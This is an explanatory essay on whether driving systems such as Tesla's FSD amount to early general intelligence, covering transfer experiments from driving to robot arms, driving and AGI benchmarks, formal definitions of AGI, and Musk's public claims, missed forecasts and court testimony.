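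The team then used the network to control a simulated robot arm, adding a second network to output the arm's actions. They tested the system on LIBERO Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera position, lighting, layout and other features of each task. It succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 and 62.2 per cent for two versions of Fast-WAM, whose design the team followed, and 85.5 per cent for the best system in the comparison. When only the camera moved, Xiaomi's system succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time and the best one 83.1 per cent. That gap is surprisingly large given that the model's makers stress its grasp of geometry.

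Xiaomi attributes the result to what the network had learned beforehand. That is plausible, but every version of the network was trained on driving data, so it is unclear how much the 5.4 million driving clips contributed, if anything. The 3.6 million robot clips are an obvious alternative explanation. They were part of the pre-training from the start, although the comparison table lists the system as having no "embodied" pre-training. For driving, the same team ran a controlled comparison in which adding the world model, with everything else fixed, raised a planner's score on the NAVSIM driving benchmark from 94.9 to 95.3. An equivalent experiment on the arm, with and without the driving clips, would have tested transfer directly.

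*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* also gives a rare breakdown of what driving recordings contain. Of the driving clips, 88.8 per cent show city streets and 97.7 per cent show few people or none. A network could learn from these clips how buildings and parked vehicles slide past a moving camera, but they would give it few examples of everyday actions such as opening a drawer. In the general video, 12.4 per cent of clips are set indoors, but more than half are outdoor city scenes, so a fair comparison with driving video would require removing the roads from the general video first.

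### Learning from other bodies

Robot researchers have for years studied a related problem called cross-embodiment learning, which means training a network on data from one kind of body and using it to control another. One such study, *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024), added recordings from small wheeled robots and from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam footage, to the training data for robot arms. Success on five difficult tabletop tasks improved by 20 per cent.

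They did this by expressing the actions of arms and vehicles in matching coordinates, so that "forward" meant the same thing relative to the camera for both. When an arm with a camera near its gripper reaches for a cup, its images resemble those from a car approaching a parked van. This is the most direct published support for the third step, and it suggests that what transfers is how a view changes as the camera moves. But the 20 per cent is the combined effect of the driving and the wheeled robots, and the researchers still had to collect demonstrations on their own arms. They write that navigation policies can work on a new robot without further training, but manipulation policies need data from the particular arm.

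The coordinates used to describe a robot's actions can greatly affect transfer. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a test of a robot on four tasks for which it had no demonstrations, only related ones from a different robot. With one shared description of actions for all robots, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7.5 per cent without the shared description and to 12.5 per cent with part of it removed. A test of transfer from driving could therefore fail because the experimenter connected what the driving system learned to the robot arm badly, so she should try several connections before concluding that there was nothing to transfer.

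Other studies have cleaner designs that researchers could reuse for driving. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) excluded every recording of the target robot from the first round of training, which covered about 55 hours, and then allowed only 50 demonstrations on that robot. The method improved two different policies on all the tasks. *EgoX* (2026) added recordings of people, then of other robots, then of the target robot doing other jobs. Together, these sources raised average task progress by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 under familiar conditions, and by 0.23 under unfamiliar ones. Dashcam footage could be another step in such a sequence, and the resulting change in task progress would measure how much driving data helps with other tasks.

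Recordings of people using their hands are also a strong alternative to driving data. *EWAM* (2026) compares two policies trained on the same mixture of 60 robot and 30 human recordings. The one first trained on human data succeeded on a real robot 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the one first trained on robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that skills learned from first-person video of people carried over to a robot with a shorter arm and a three-fingered hand, after an intermediate round of training that included a small amount of that robot's own data. Anyone can collect such video with a camera on a headband, and it shows the cups, drawers and zips that a household robot must handle. Tesla chose human data for the first lessons at its academy, which suggests that its engineers see the same advantage.

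Training on data from more kinds of robots does not always help. *HEX* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and carry things, found that pre-training helped when it covered enough relevant movements. It warns that a limited mixture of data from different robots may introduce "harmful inductive biases", or tendencies to generalise badly. It recommends choosing varied data that is relevant to the task rather than simply adding more robots. A car is very different from a dishwasher-loading arm, so the warning applies fairly strongly to driving data.

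### From general models to driving

There is still little evidence that what is learned from driving carries over to other tasks, but developers now routinely adapt models trained on other tasks to driving. In 2024 Waymo presented EMMA, a research model it built by training Google's Gemini further on driving. EMMA receives camera images and a text description of the route and the car's recent positions, and it writes the car's future positions as text. Waymo found that EMMA did better at planning, detecting objects and mapping the road when it learned all three together. Waymo also listed serious limits. EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar and needed a lot of computing power.

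Nvidia built Alpamayo on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model for physical tasks in general. In Nvidia's tests, a version of Alpamayo that reasoned in words before choosing a path planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than one that only produced paths. *PHYSWAM* builds on Nvidia's Cosmos 3, whose design is based on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model from Alibaba. PHYSWAM's training left the part that processes text unchanged and altered only the part that generates video, distances and motion. The additions for camera geometry were set to zero at the start so that they wouldn't disturb what the network had already learned.

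Both of Xiaomi's models started as general models, one as MiMo-VL and the other as Wan2.2, a video generator. Xiaomi also used a general model, Qwen3.8, to write descriptions of the clips that its simulator was trained on.

General models can do moderately well on driving tests before being trained to drive. The table shows five of the twelve driving benchmarks from a late 2025 comparison in *MiMo-Embodied*.

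| Benchmark | MiMo-VL, general | Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | RoboTron-Drive, driving specialist | Xiaomi's combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveAction: driving decisions | 78.9 | 73.5 | 58.9 | 81.0 |
| LingoQA: questions about driving video | 54.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| MME-RealWorld: detailed traffic scenes | 54.1 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 60.3 |
| IDKB: traffic law and driving knowledge | 18.9 | 23.2 | 8.3 | 43.4 |
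| DRAMA: marking the main hazard | 51.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 |

On driving decisions, MiMo-VL beat the specialist by 20 points without any special training, and all of Xiaomi's later work added only two more. The specialist did badly on tests unlike those it had trained for, as one would expect from narrow learning. The zeros on DRAMA probably have more to do with answer format than visual ability. One version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 54.3 on that test, while a version ten times larger scored zero. Newer general models may do better on all of these tests.

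High scores on such questions can be misleading. Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues found that models gave plausible answers even without an image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 images and covers 17 conditions: clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, blur or a dead camera, and no image at all. Some models' scores hardly fell when the images were unusable, partly because the correct answers were unevenly distributed. If most cars are going straight ahead, a model can do well by always answering "straight ahead", much as on nuScenes.

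DriveBench takes its scenes from DriveLM, which is also one of Xiaomi's twelve driving benchmarks. Some of the rise in Xiaomi's driving scores, from 32.7 to 57.4 after training on driving alone, may therefore come from learning which answers are common. The same may be true of the robot scores. Repeating the tests with blank images would show how much of each gain depends on what is in the picture.

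Tests of planning and video are harder to pass with general knowledge alone. On NAVSIM, where a model has to propose a path, the general vision-language model InternVL3 scored 86.0 after training on the benchmark's own driving data. Xiaomi's model, which had already learned from a large collection of driving and robot questions, scored 86.5 after the same number of passes through the NAVSIM data. The models differ in other ways, but half a point is a small gain from so much specialised training.

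General video generators score almost as well as Xiaomi's specialised network. In November 2026 *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compared several of them with it on 118 driving scenes from PAI-Bench-G, a benchmark for video of the physical world. Xiaomi's network, which began as a copy of the general generator Wan2.2, scored 78.0. The original Wan2.2 scored 76.1, and HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general generator from Tencent, scored 77.4. On 174 robot scenes, the gap between Xiaomi's network and the best general model was 0.1. The scores measure how clear and steady the video is, not whether the scene responds correctly to a car's actions, where specialised training may matter much more.

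### What the order of development implies

Developers of driving systems begin with general models, but developers of robots and general models do not begin with driving networks. This suggests that driving is not an especially good way to start learning about the world. It also fits Patel's point that models trained on text and images already have much of the common sense a driver needs. Importing that knowledge is easier than waiting until a fleet has encountered enough policemen with raised hands and mattresses coming loose from roof racks.

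Convenience explains some of this. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, but the companies with the best driving networks keep them private, so outsiders have had little chance to build on them. A general model is also a good starting point for reading X-rays, even though X-rays contain things worth learning. Driving data could still improve a general model that lacked experience of acting in the world, and there is a hint of this in the mixed run at Xiaomi. In that case driving would be a later stage of training, and it would be wrong to call a self-driving system a "baby" general intelligence.

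Tesla is the most important possible exception. According to Sina, Elluswamy told an audience in June 2026 that huge amounts of fleet data were the only way to learn the correct mapping from billions of pixels to two commands. If Tesla's network did learn most of what it has learned from driving, it would be the ideal subject for the dishwasher experiment.

When a driving system is built from a general model, the experiment needs one more control. Suppose a network descended from Qwen3-VL learns to drive and then learns to load a dishwasher quickly. It may have learned to recognize cups before it was trained on any driving data, so it should be compared with the same general model before driving training. Xiaomi has published the closest result to this comparison, in which the robot score was 47.7 before driving training and 44.5 after.

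## How do definitions of general intelligence grade a driving system?

Even if learning to drive helped a network load a dishwasher, whether that was progress toward general intelligence would depend on the definition. Some researchers have defined general intelligence precisely enough to grade a machine. Their definitions can be applied to a hypothetical driverless car that drives well in the cities where it operates and does nothing else. It resembles a Waymo car but has no general vision-language model on board, so its grade would depend only on its driving.

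### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what informal definitions of intelligence have in common and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the car's software. μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

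In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. Almost any learner will soon answer "one" every time, because that is the most likely result. If the shortest description of this game is 20 bits long, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A program that describes roads, weather and traffic would need far more than 1,000 bits, which is only enough for 125 letters of plain text. Even at 1,000 bits, the weight of driving would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

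Driving in Phoenix and driving in San Francisco count as different environments, but this barely raises the car's score. Their descriptions contain the same 1,000 bits about roads and traffic, so all the driving environments have a combined weight of no more than about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Driving perfectly in every city would add less to the car's score than learning the coin game.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess computer, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because that learner can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. A self-driving car would presumably rank below the basic learner too.

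Nobody can calculate the exact score of any of these agents, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. A researcher would have to try all the shorter programs, and she couldn't always tell which ones would run forever. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though it is also impossible to check completely.

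The more serious objection is to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple ones, which is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who weighted environments by their importance to people would give driving far more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The car's score would then be much higher, but it would still come entirely from one activity.

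### How efficiently the system learned

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. This doesn't follow for a program, because its developer can give it any level of skill through unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a developer could record so many screens from a video game that every possible screen resembles a recorded one, and store the right move for each recording. A program that looks up the most similar screen would then play very well, but it would be useless at any other game.

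Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the score is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, such as a map that engineers have loaded into a car. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that got everything right in training do not already supply.

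If a learner reaches full skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and its priors and experience sum to 1, the task adds 0.4 to its score. If they sum to 20, the task adds only 0.02. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles can't be entered directly into the formula as experience, because repetition counts only if the learner still has something to gain from it. A thousand trips down the same empty street count as much more experience for a system that needed them all than for one that learned everything from the first trip.

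A car can also score zero while driving perfectly. If its training covered everything it needs to drive in its cities, the generalization difficulty is zero, which makes the whole product zero. It can score above zero only if it copes with situations for which its training did not fully prepare it.

Chollet places driving fairly high on his spectrum of generalization. The lowest level is no generalization, and the next is local generalization, which means handling new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalization covers a whole category of activity, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization, the highest level, means handling entirely new kinds of task, as people can. Chollet writes that a Level 5 car "could be said to display broad generalization", as could a robot that made coffee in a kitchen it had never entered.

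The car in the example drives only in certain cities, so it falls somewhere between local and broad generalization. Chollet's definition of broad generalization also rules out further human intervention, which counts against a car that gets help from remote staff to identify what is around it. Even so, his spectrum offers the best support for calling driving a step toward general intelligence. He describes the history of AI as slow progress up the spectrum, and a car that could drive anywhere would be one level below people.

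But Chollet doesn't think a system becomes more general by getting better at one task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without most of the general abilities, such as planning and learning, that researchers had once expected a champion to need. In Chollet's words, "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". He also cites a later system, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

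Chollet also distinguishes the learning process from what it produces. He calls a trained network with fixed parameters a "skill program" and attributes the intelligence to the system that produced it. On this view, the candidate for early general intelligence is Tesla's training process, perhaps together with its engineers, and not the software in the car. This fits the reading of Musk's remark in which Tesla's method, rather than its current car, will grow into general intelligence. To test that claim, Tesla could apply the same process to tasks unrelated to driving and report how much data each one took.

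### Tests with no instructions

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. They require no language and no facts learned at school.

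ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the earlier static puzzles with small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things and noticing what changes, and then win. The score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with human players. A comparable driving test would put the driver in a car with reversed steering, in a yard where touching orange cones earns points and touching blue ones loses them, without explaining either. Most people would work this out within a few minutes. A driving policy with fixed parameters would keep steering the wrong way and trying to avoid every cone.

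A low score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a driving system adapts badly on the road. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The yard with the cones would be a fairer test for a car because it uses the car's own cameras and controls. But a system that had to be retrained for every such yard wouldn't show the kind of adaptability Chollet has in mind.

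### Performance and generality as separate scales

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called *Levels of AGI*, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the grid to the SAE levels of driving automation. However, a level on the grid describes how well a system performs compared with people, which an SAE level does not.

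Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below Competent is "Emerging". The grid also separates narrow systems from general ones. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), narrow means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. The general models of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.

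The car clearly belongs in the narrow column, but its level is harder to determine. Waymo's crash record suggests at least Competent and perhaps Expert. But that record compares a fleet with the average for human drivers, while the levels are defined by percentiles, which require ranking individual drivers. At 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has one about every 36 years, so hardly anyone drives long enough for their crash record to show how well they drive.

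Emerging AGI is the only category on this grid that fits "early" or "baby" general intelligence, and the car can't reach it by driving better. Improvement would make it a Virtuoso or Superhuman driver, still in the narrow column. To move to the general column, it would have to take on many other tasks, and that column counts non-physical tasks rather than physical ones like driving. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities add to a system's generality but do not make them a requirement.

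Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a grid with only two columns, narrow and general, because it has no place for a system partway between them. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a middle column, "broad", for a diverse set of tasks across several domains. A single model that ran both Tesla's cars and its humanoid robots might one day qualify as broad, but a system that only drives would not.

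*How Far Are We From AGI?* (2024) calls the first level of its scale "Embryonic AGI", a term close to "baby". Systems at this level usually match or beat people at specific benchmark tasks. A good driverless car might meet that description, but so would the chess computer Deep Blue. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

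### Ten abilities, ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It starts from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. An AI that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

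Hendrycks and colleagues have not graded a car, so these figures are estimates made with their rules. Vision and speed are the abilities a driver most obviously uses. A car with full marks for both and none for the other eight abilities would score 20 per cent. Two small subtests within those eight, one on keeping track of one's location and one on planning, are also relevant to driving. Full marks on them would raise the score to 22 per cent.

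The real figure is much lower, because most of the subtests require things that the car can't do at all.

| Subtest | Worth | What it takes to pass | Generous mark for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 4% | One of five tasks for half marks, all five for full marks | 2% |
| Making images and video | 3% | Draw a dog in a park, a labelled diagram, a bear catching a fish | 0% |
| Visual reasoning | 2% | Over 80% on each of five tests, including folded cubes, charts and clock faces | 0% |
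| Spatial scanning | 1% | Solve mazes, join dots, find one figure in a crowded picture | 0% |
| Simple and choice reaction time | 2% | React to a flash, or to one of several signals, as fast as an educated adult | 2% |
| Visual search | 1% | Quickly find a target among other things | 1% |
| Seven other speed tests | 7% | Read, copy text, calculate, compare names, move a mouse and so on | 0% |

The marks for reaction time seem fair, since braking on red and going on green means responding differently to different signals. Visual search is more doubtful, because the car looks for pedestrians and the test might require finding a bell. The 2 per cent for perception is the most generous mark. Two of the five tasks require captions, which a car without language can't write, and another requires sorting everyday pictures into categories as fine as breeds of dog. The car has its best chance on the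 task of judging whether a short video is physically possible. If it contains a world model, researchers might be able to detect when a scene violates the model's forecasts, but the car would have to be right more than 85 per cent of the time about animated scenes that look nothing like a street.

The car therefore scores about 5 per cent with generous marking. With strict marking it scores zero, because the examiner gives the instructions in words. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, so even the car's unrealistic upper limit of 22 per cent is below GPT-4's score. Newer models may do better.

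The profiles are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 scored 4 per cent for vision and 3 per cent for speed. Its speed marks all came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it scored zero on both reaction tests, on which the car would easily beat it. Both GPT models also scored zero for storing long-term memories, as would a car whose parameters stay fixed after training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such a weakness. They say a system with 90 per cent overall but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia.

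Under this framework, a physical world model might also be only a small part of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the video task represents efforts to build world models with an intuitive grasp of physics, and passing it alone earns 2 per cent. A grasp of physics would help with some other questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but that question is part of a commonsense test worth another 2 per cent, and the system has to answer it in words.

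### Do these tests favour language?

A defender of Musk's name for FSD could object, with some justification, that these definitions are tests for chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they exclude six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' list of 16.

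If all six were put back and every ability had equal weight, each would be worth 6.25 per cent. Three of the six concern movement. If the car got full marks for those three and kept its earlier marks, it would score about 22 per cent. GPT-4, with nothing for the physical abilities, would fall to 17 per cent and GPT-5 to 36. The choice of abilities can change which system scores higher, and the defender is right that someone had to make that choice.

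The car should get much less than full marks for movement, however. Psychologists test movement with tasks such as picking up small pins, keeping a hand steady and balancing on one foot. The car can steer precisely, but it has no fingers and controls little besides its direction and speed. With full marks for one movement ability instead of three, it would score about 9 per cent.

The defender has a better point about the format of the tests. Planning, keeping track of location and working out what another person knows are part of what makes driving hard, and the framework tests all three. These subtests are worth 4 per cent together, but the car gets nothing for them because it can't read. An examiner could instead test these skills through the car's cameras and controls. She could drive it into an unfamiliar car park, block the way it came in and see whether it finds another way out. She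 could also check whether it allows for a cyclist who is looking the other way and can't know the car is there. If the car passed all of these subtests, its estimated score on the original framework would rise from 5 to 9 per cent, a third of GPT-4's score.

The car does badly on the other two definitions, Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, because it can do only one thing and does not learn others. Its lack of language can't explain these low grades. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include language, and an agent could earn a high score without knowing a word. Chollet deliberately keeps language out of his puzzles.

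*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on *Levels of AGI*, argues that existing efforts miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a fuller list of the abilities that an AGI should match. A longer list might give the car more subtests to pass, but it would also add subtests that the car can't attempt. Adding physical work to the definition would have a similar effect. Driving would count, but so would cooking, plumbing, nursing and picking fruit, and a clumsy household robot that could do a little of each might well outscore an excellent self-driving car.

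## Why was the name "baby AGI" contested?

When Musk called Tesla's software "Baby AGI", he did not say which definition of AGI he meant, and at other times he used names with different implications. Some objections to the name were about the wording. Others arose because Musk runs the company that sells the software, and by 2026 his statements about Tesla and AI had come up in court.

### From the car to the robot

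| Date | What Musk said | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | "The car has a mind" | Tesla's cars |
| 18 October 2023 | "Baby AGI" | Tesla's AI system |
| 29 December 2023 | "Mini AGI" | FSD |
| December 2025 | "This is the path to AGI" | How the car turns camera input into control |
| 4 March 2026 | Tesla will be "one of the companies to make AGI" | Tesla, probably through a humanoid robot |
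| End of April 2026 | "No", under oath | Whether Tesla has concrete plans to pursue AGI |

Musk was most cautious in August 2023, when he commented on a post by an FSD enthusiast. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla cars now have a mind*, he wrote that Tesla "may have figured out some aspects of AGI" and that the car's mind was "not an enormous mind". By October he had dropped "may" and "some aspects", but he still qualified the claim with "basically".

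In 2023 Musk was describing something he thought already existed. The wording in Deep News' *Musk Explains How Tesla's FSD Achieves "Human-Like" Driving* (2025) is different, because a car can be on the path to AGI without having any general intelligence yet. In March 2026 he predicted that Tesla would probably be the first to make AGI in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". Reporters disagreed on what this meant. Kanchwala took "atom-shaping" to mean handling matter at microscopic scales, while Ekpotu (2026), in *Elon Musk*, took the phrase as a reference to Tesla's robot, Optimus. Ekpotu's reading is more likely, since people in the industry often say "atoms" for physical things and "bits" for software.

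The robot was part of Musk's argument from the beginning. On the October 2023 call, he said the driving software would enable Optimus to learn to do things "simply by looking", according to Insider Monkey. A robot that could cook, clean and mend a fence would be much easier to call general than a car is, but its abilities would support the 2023 remark only if they came from the driving software.

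A week after the March post, Musk confirmed that Digital Optimus would be a joint project with xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026) describes the project as bringing xAI's chatbot, Grok, into Tesla's products. If Grok supplies the general knowledge, Tesla is adding something to its products that its driving data did not provide.

### Does a driving network grow?

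"Baby" seems to be the wrong word because a baby learns from its own experience and becomes an adult, while the network in a Tesla doesn't change until the company sends a new version. A year of commuting may give Tesla useful recordings, but it doesn't by itself change how the car drives.

A defender of the name can reply that the growth happens across versions. Tesla collects recordings from its cars, trains a larger network and replaces the old one. Version 15 of FSD was meant to have about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Requiring all the learning to take place inside one car would be arbitrary. If each version starts from what the last one learned, the series could develop much as a child does.

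That is a fair reply about driving skill. However, a child gets better at many things at once, most of which her parents never planned to teach her, while successive versions of FSD have all done the same job.

Some of Tesla's cars have also reached a physical limit. In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3, the computer in millions of older Teslas, lacks the memory bandwidth for unsupervised driving, as Electrek reports. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data, including a network's parameters, out of memory. Suppose a network has 3 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the chip has to read them all 36 times a second. That takes

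3 billion × 36 = 108 billion bytes a second,

and a network ten times larger would need ten times the bandwidth. Engineers can shrink a network to fit an older chip, but Musk had already conceded in January 2025 that Hardware 3 would not deliver unsupervised driving. For the owners of those cars, waiting for the baby to grow up is no use without new hardware.

### What does "understand" add?

Musk argued in October 2023 that a car "has to understand reality in order to drive". "Understand" can mean predicting something well enough to act on it, but in everyday speech it usually means more, including knowing why the thing happens and what else would follow. A tide table predicts when a harbour will be deep enough for a boat, but nobody would say that the table understands how the moon causes tides. The objection is that Musk uses the first meaning when he argues that driving requires understanding,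 and the second when he concludes that the car has the beginnings of general intelligence.

In December 2025, an X user asked Musk how the car could understand the world around it. According to Deep News, he answered, "By compressing photon inputs and correlating them with actuator outputs, just as we do." An actuator is a part that moves something, such as the motor that steers the wheels. Musk was describing a driving policy, and his description also fits ALVINN, the tiny network that steered a van in 1989. If correlating images with steering is enough for understanding, then ALVINN understood the world too, and we learn very little about FSD by saying that it does.

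The best defence of the name is that we can test only what a system does. An examiner decides that a learner driver understands a junction because she gives way to the right cars. It would be absurd to fail her for lacking inner comprehension that made no difference to what she did, and it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

This defence answers the objection that a machine could only ever appear to understand. But the examiner can also ask the learner what she would do if the traffic lights failed, or why cyclists keep away from parked cars. Understanding has many functions, and driving correctly through a familiar junction is only one of them. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits did almost perfectly on a functional test of prediction but failed one on gravity. A functional standard therefore doesn't justify Musk's wording unless the car also passes tests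 that a shortcut would fail.

Musk's use of the word "mind" in August 2023 is harder to defend this way. If the word means only that the car processes information and chooses actions, then a chess computer has a mind too. It could also suggest that the car has experiences, but no driving test could support that claim.

### A claim without a test

Musk attached no test to any of these names, and no threshold that a system would have to reach to deserve one. The nearest he came was on an investor call in July 2025, when he proposed "intelligence density" as a better measure of AI. The Stack's *Tesla is so good at AI* explains that he meant intelligence per gigabyte of memory:

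density = intelligence / memory.

Musk called Grok the smartest AI overall but "a giant beast", and said that Tesla's systems beat it on density, or intelligence per unit of memory. Memory is easy to measure, but he did not explain how to measure intelligence, which is what the dispute is about. Ranking systems by density also produces odd results. The driving model in FSD version 15 has about 12,000 times as many parameters as PilotNet, Nvidia's road-following network of 2016. If each parameter takes the same amount of memory, PilotNet would be about 12 times as dense even if it had only a thousandth of the newer model's intelligence. High density may be a good reason to choose a network for a car's small computer, but it isn't a sign of generality.

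The reply to the complaint about evidence is that the car's behaviour is public, since anyone can buy or ride in a Tesla and owners have published thousands of hours of video. Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, had already reviewed FSD Beta when he responded to Musk's remark about the car's mind. He had compared its driving to that of a 14-year-old beginner who sometimes takes hard drugs, partly as praise, because he wouldn't have known how to make a car drive even that well. Lambert wrote that "the guy may not be wrong", though he was "skeptical but open-minded" about AGI. A reader replied that his own Tesla couldn't detect where the walls of his garage were.

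Both men were judging from public behaviour, as was LeCun when he told Musk that nobody had achieved Level 5. Such evidence is useful for finding faults but less useful for showing that the system drives well, partly because people choose which drives to post. Electrek noted that Musk often drew attention to supporters who showed only FSD's good performance. Even a record of every drive would not show whether the car understood the street or relied on shortcuts.

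### Investors and missed dates

Musk made the Baby AGI remark to investors, whom he had told several times that most of Tesla's value depended on self-driving. By July 2025, The Stack reported, Tesla described itself as starting to change from a car and energy company into one that was also a leader in AI and robotics. On that quarter's call, Musk said Tesla was "by far the best in the world at real AI". The Stack's reporter pointed out that Waymo was well ahead in self-driving by most measures. When someone asked where Tesla was using Optimus in its own production, Musk talked for several minutes without answering.

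The financial stakes had risen by the time of the March 2026 post. Ekpotu reports that Tesla's sales had fallen for a second year and its annual revenue had dropped for the first time, with earnings per share down 46 per cent. Musk had said Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue a year. A shareholder who believed that would care far more about the robot than about Tesla's car sales that spring.

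In July 2024 Musk said that some engineers he had tried to recruit to Tesla preferred to work on AGI. They evidently did not regard FSD as a baby AGI, or did not think that working on it was a good way to build AGI. They could have been wrong, and they may have had other reasons for turning down the job. Still, they were specialists making decisions about their own careers, and Musk himself reported their preference.

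His record on self-driving gave investors reason to be careful. These are some of the forecasts that Electrek and Ekpotu list:

| When | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road by 2020 | There were none |
| 2020 | Full self-driving capability by the end of the year | Tesla missed the date |
| 2021 | Reliability above a human driver's that year | Tesla missed the date |
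| 2022 | A purpose-built robotaxi in production by 2024 | Tesla missed the date |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of the year | In March 2026 Tesla had about 30 in Austin, most of them not in regular use |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD "probably" in the fourth quarter | Tesla now gives the second quarter of 2027 for customers' own cars |

Musk's missed forecasts are a reason to doubt his descriptions of Tesla's software as well as his dates. A forecast that something will happen this year depends on a judgement of how good the software already is, and Musk repeatedly thought it was better than it was. He may have been wrong only about timing when he predicted that self-driving would work, since Tesla now runs robotaxis with nobody supervising in the car. Karpathy, its former head of AI, said in June 2025 that self-driving was still unsolved but was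 "definitely going to succeed", according to Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*.

None of this makes the claim about general intelligence false. People who sell umbrellas have a motive to predict rain, and it still rains. What a motive does is reduce how much one can learn from the fact that somebody made the claim. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(he says it | it is true) / P(he says it | it is false).

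Suppose an investor gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Musk is three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, his making it raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If he would make it either way because it helps the share price, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall. His motive doesn't change the weight of the evidence from driving tests and experiments on transfer.

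### Under oath

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and later sued it, claiming it had betrayed its mission. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, less than two months after he posted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. According to Electrek, a lawyer asked him whether Tesla had concrete plans to pursue AGI, and he answered "No". Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Got Badly Humiliated in Court* (2026) quotes him as saying "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" and adds that his March post became an exhibit in the case.

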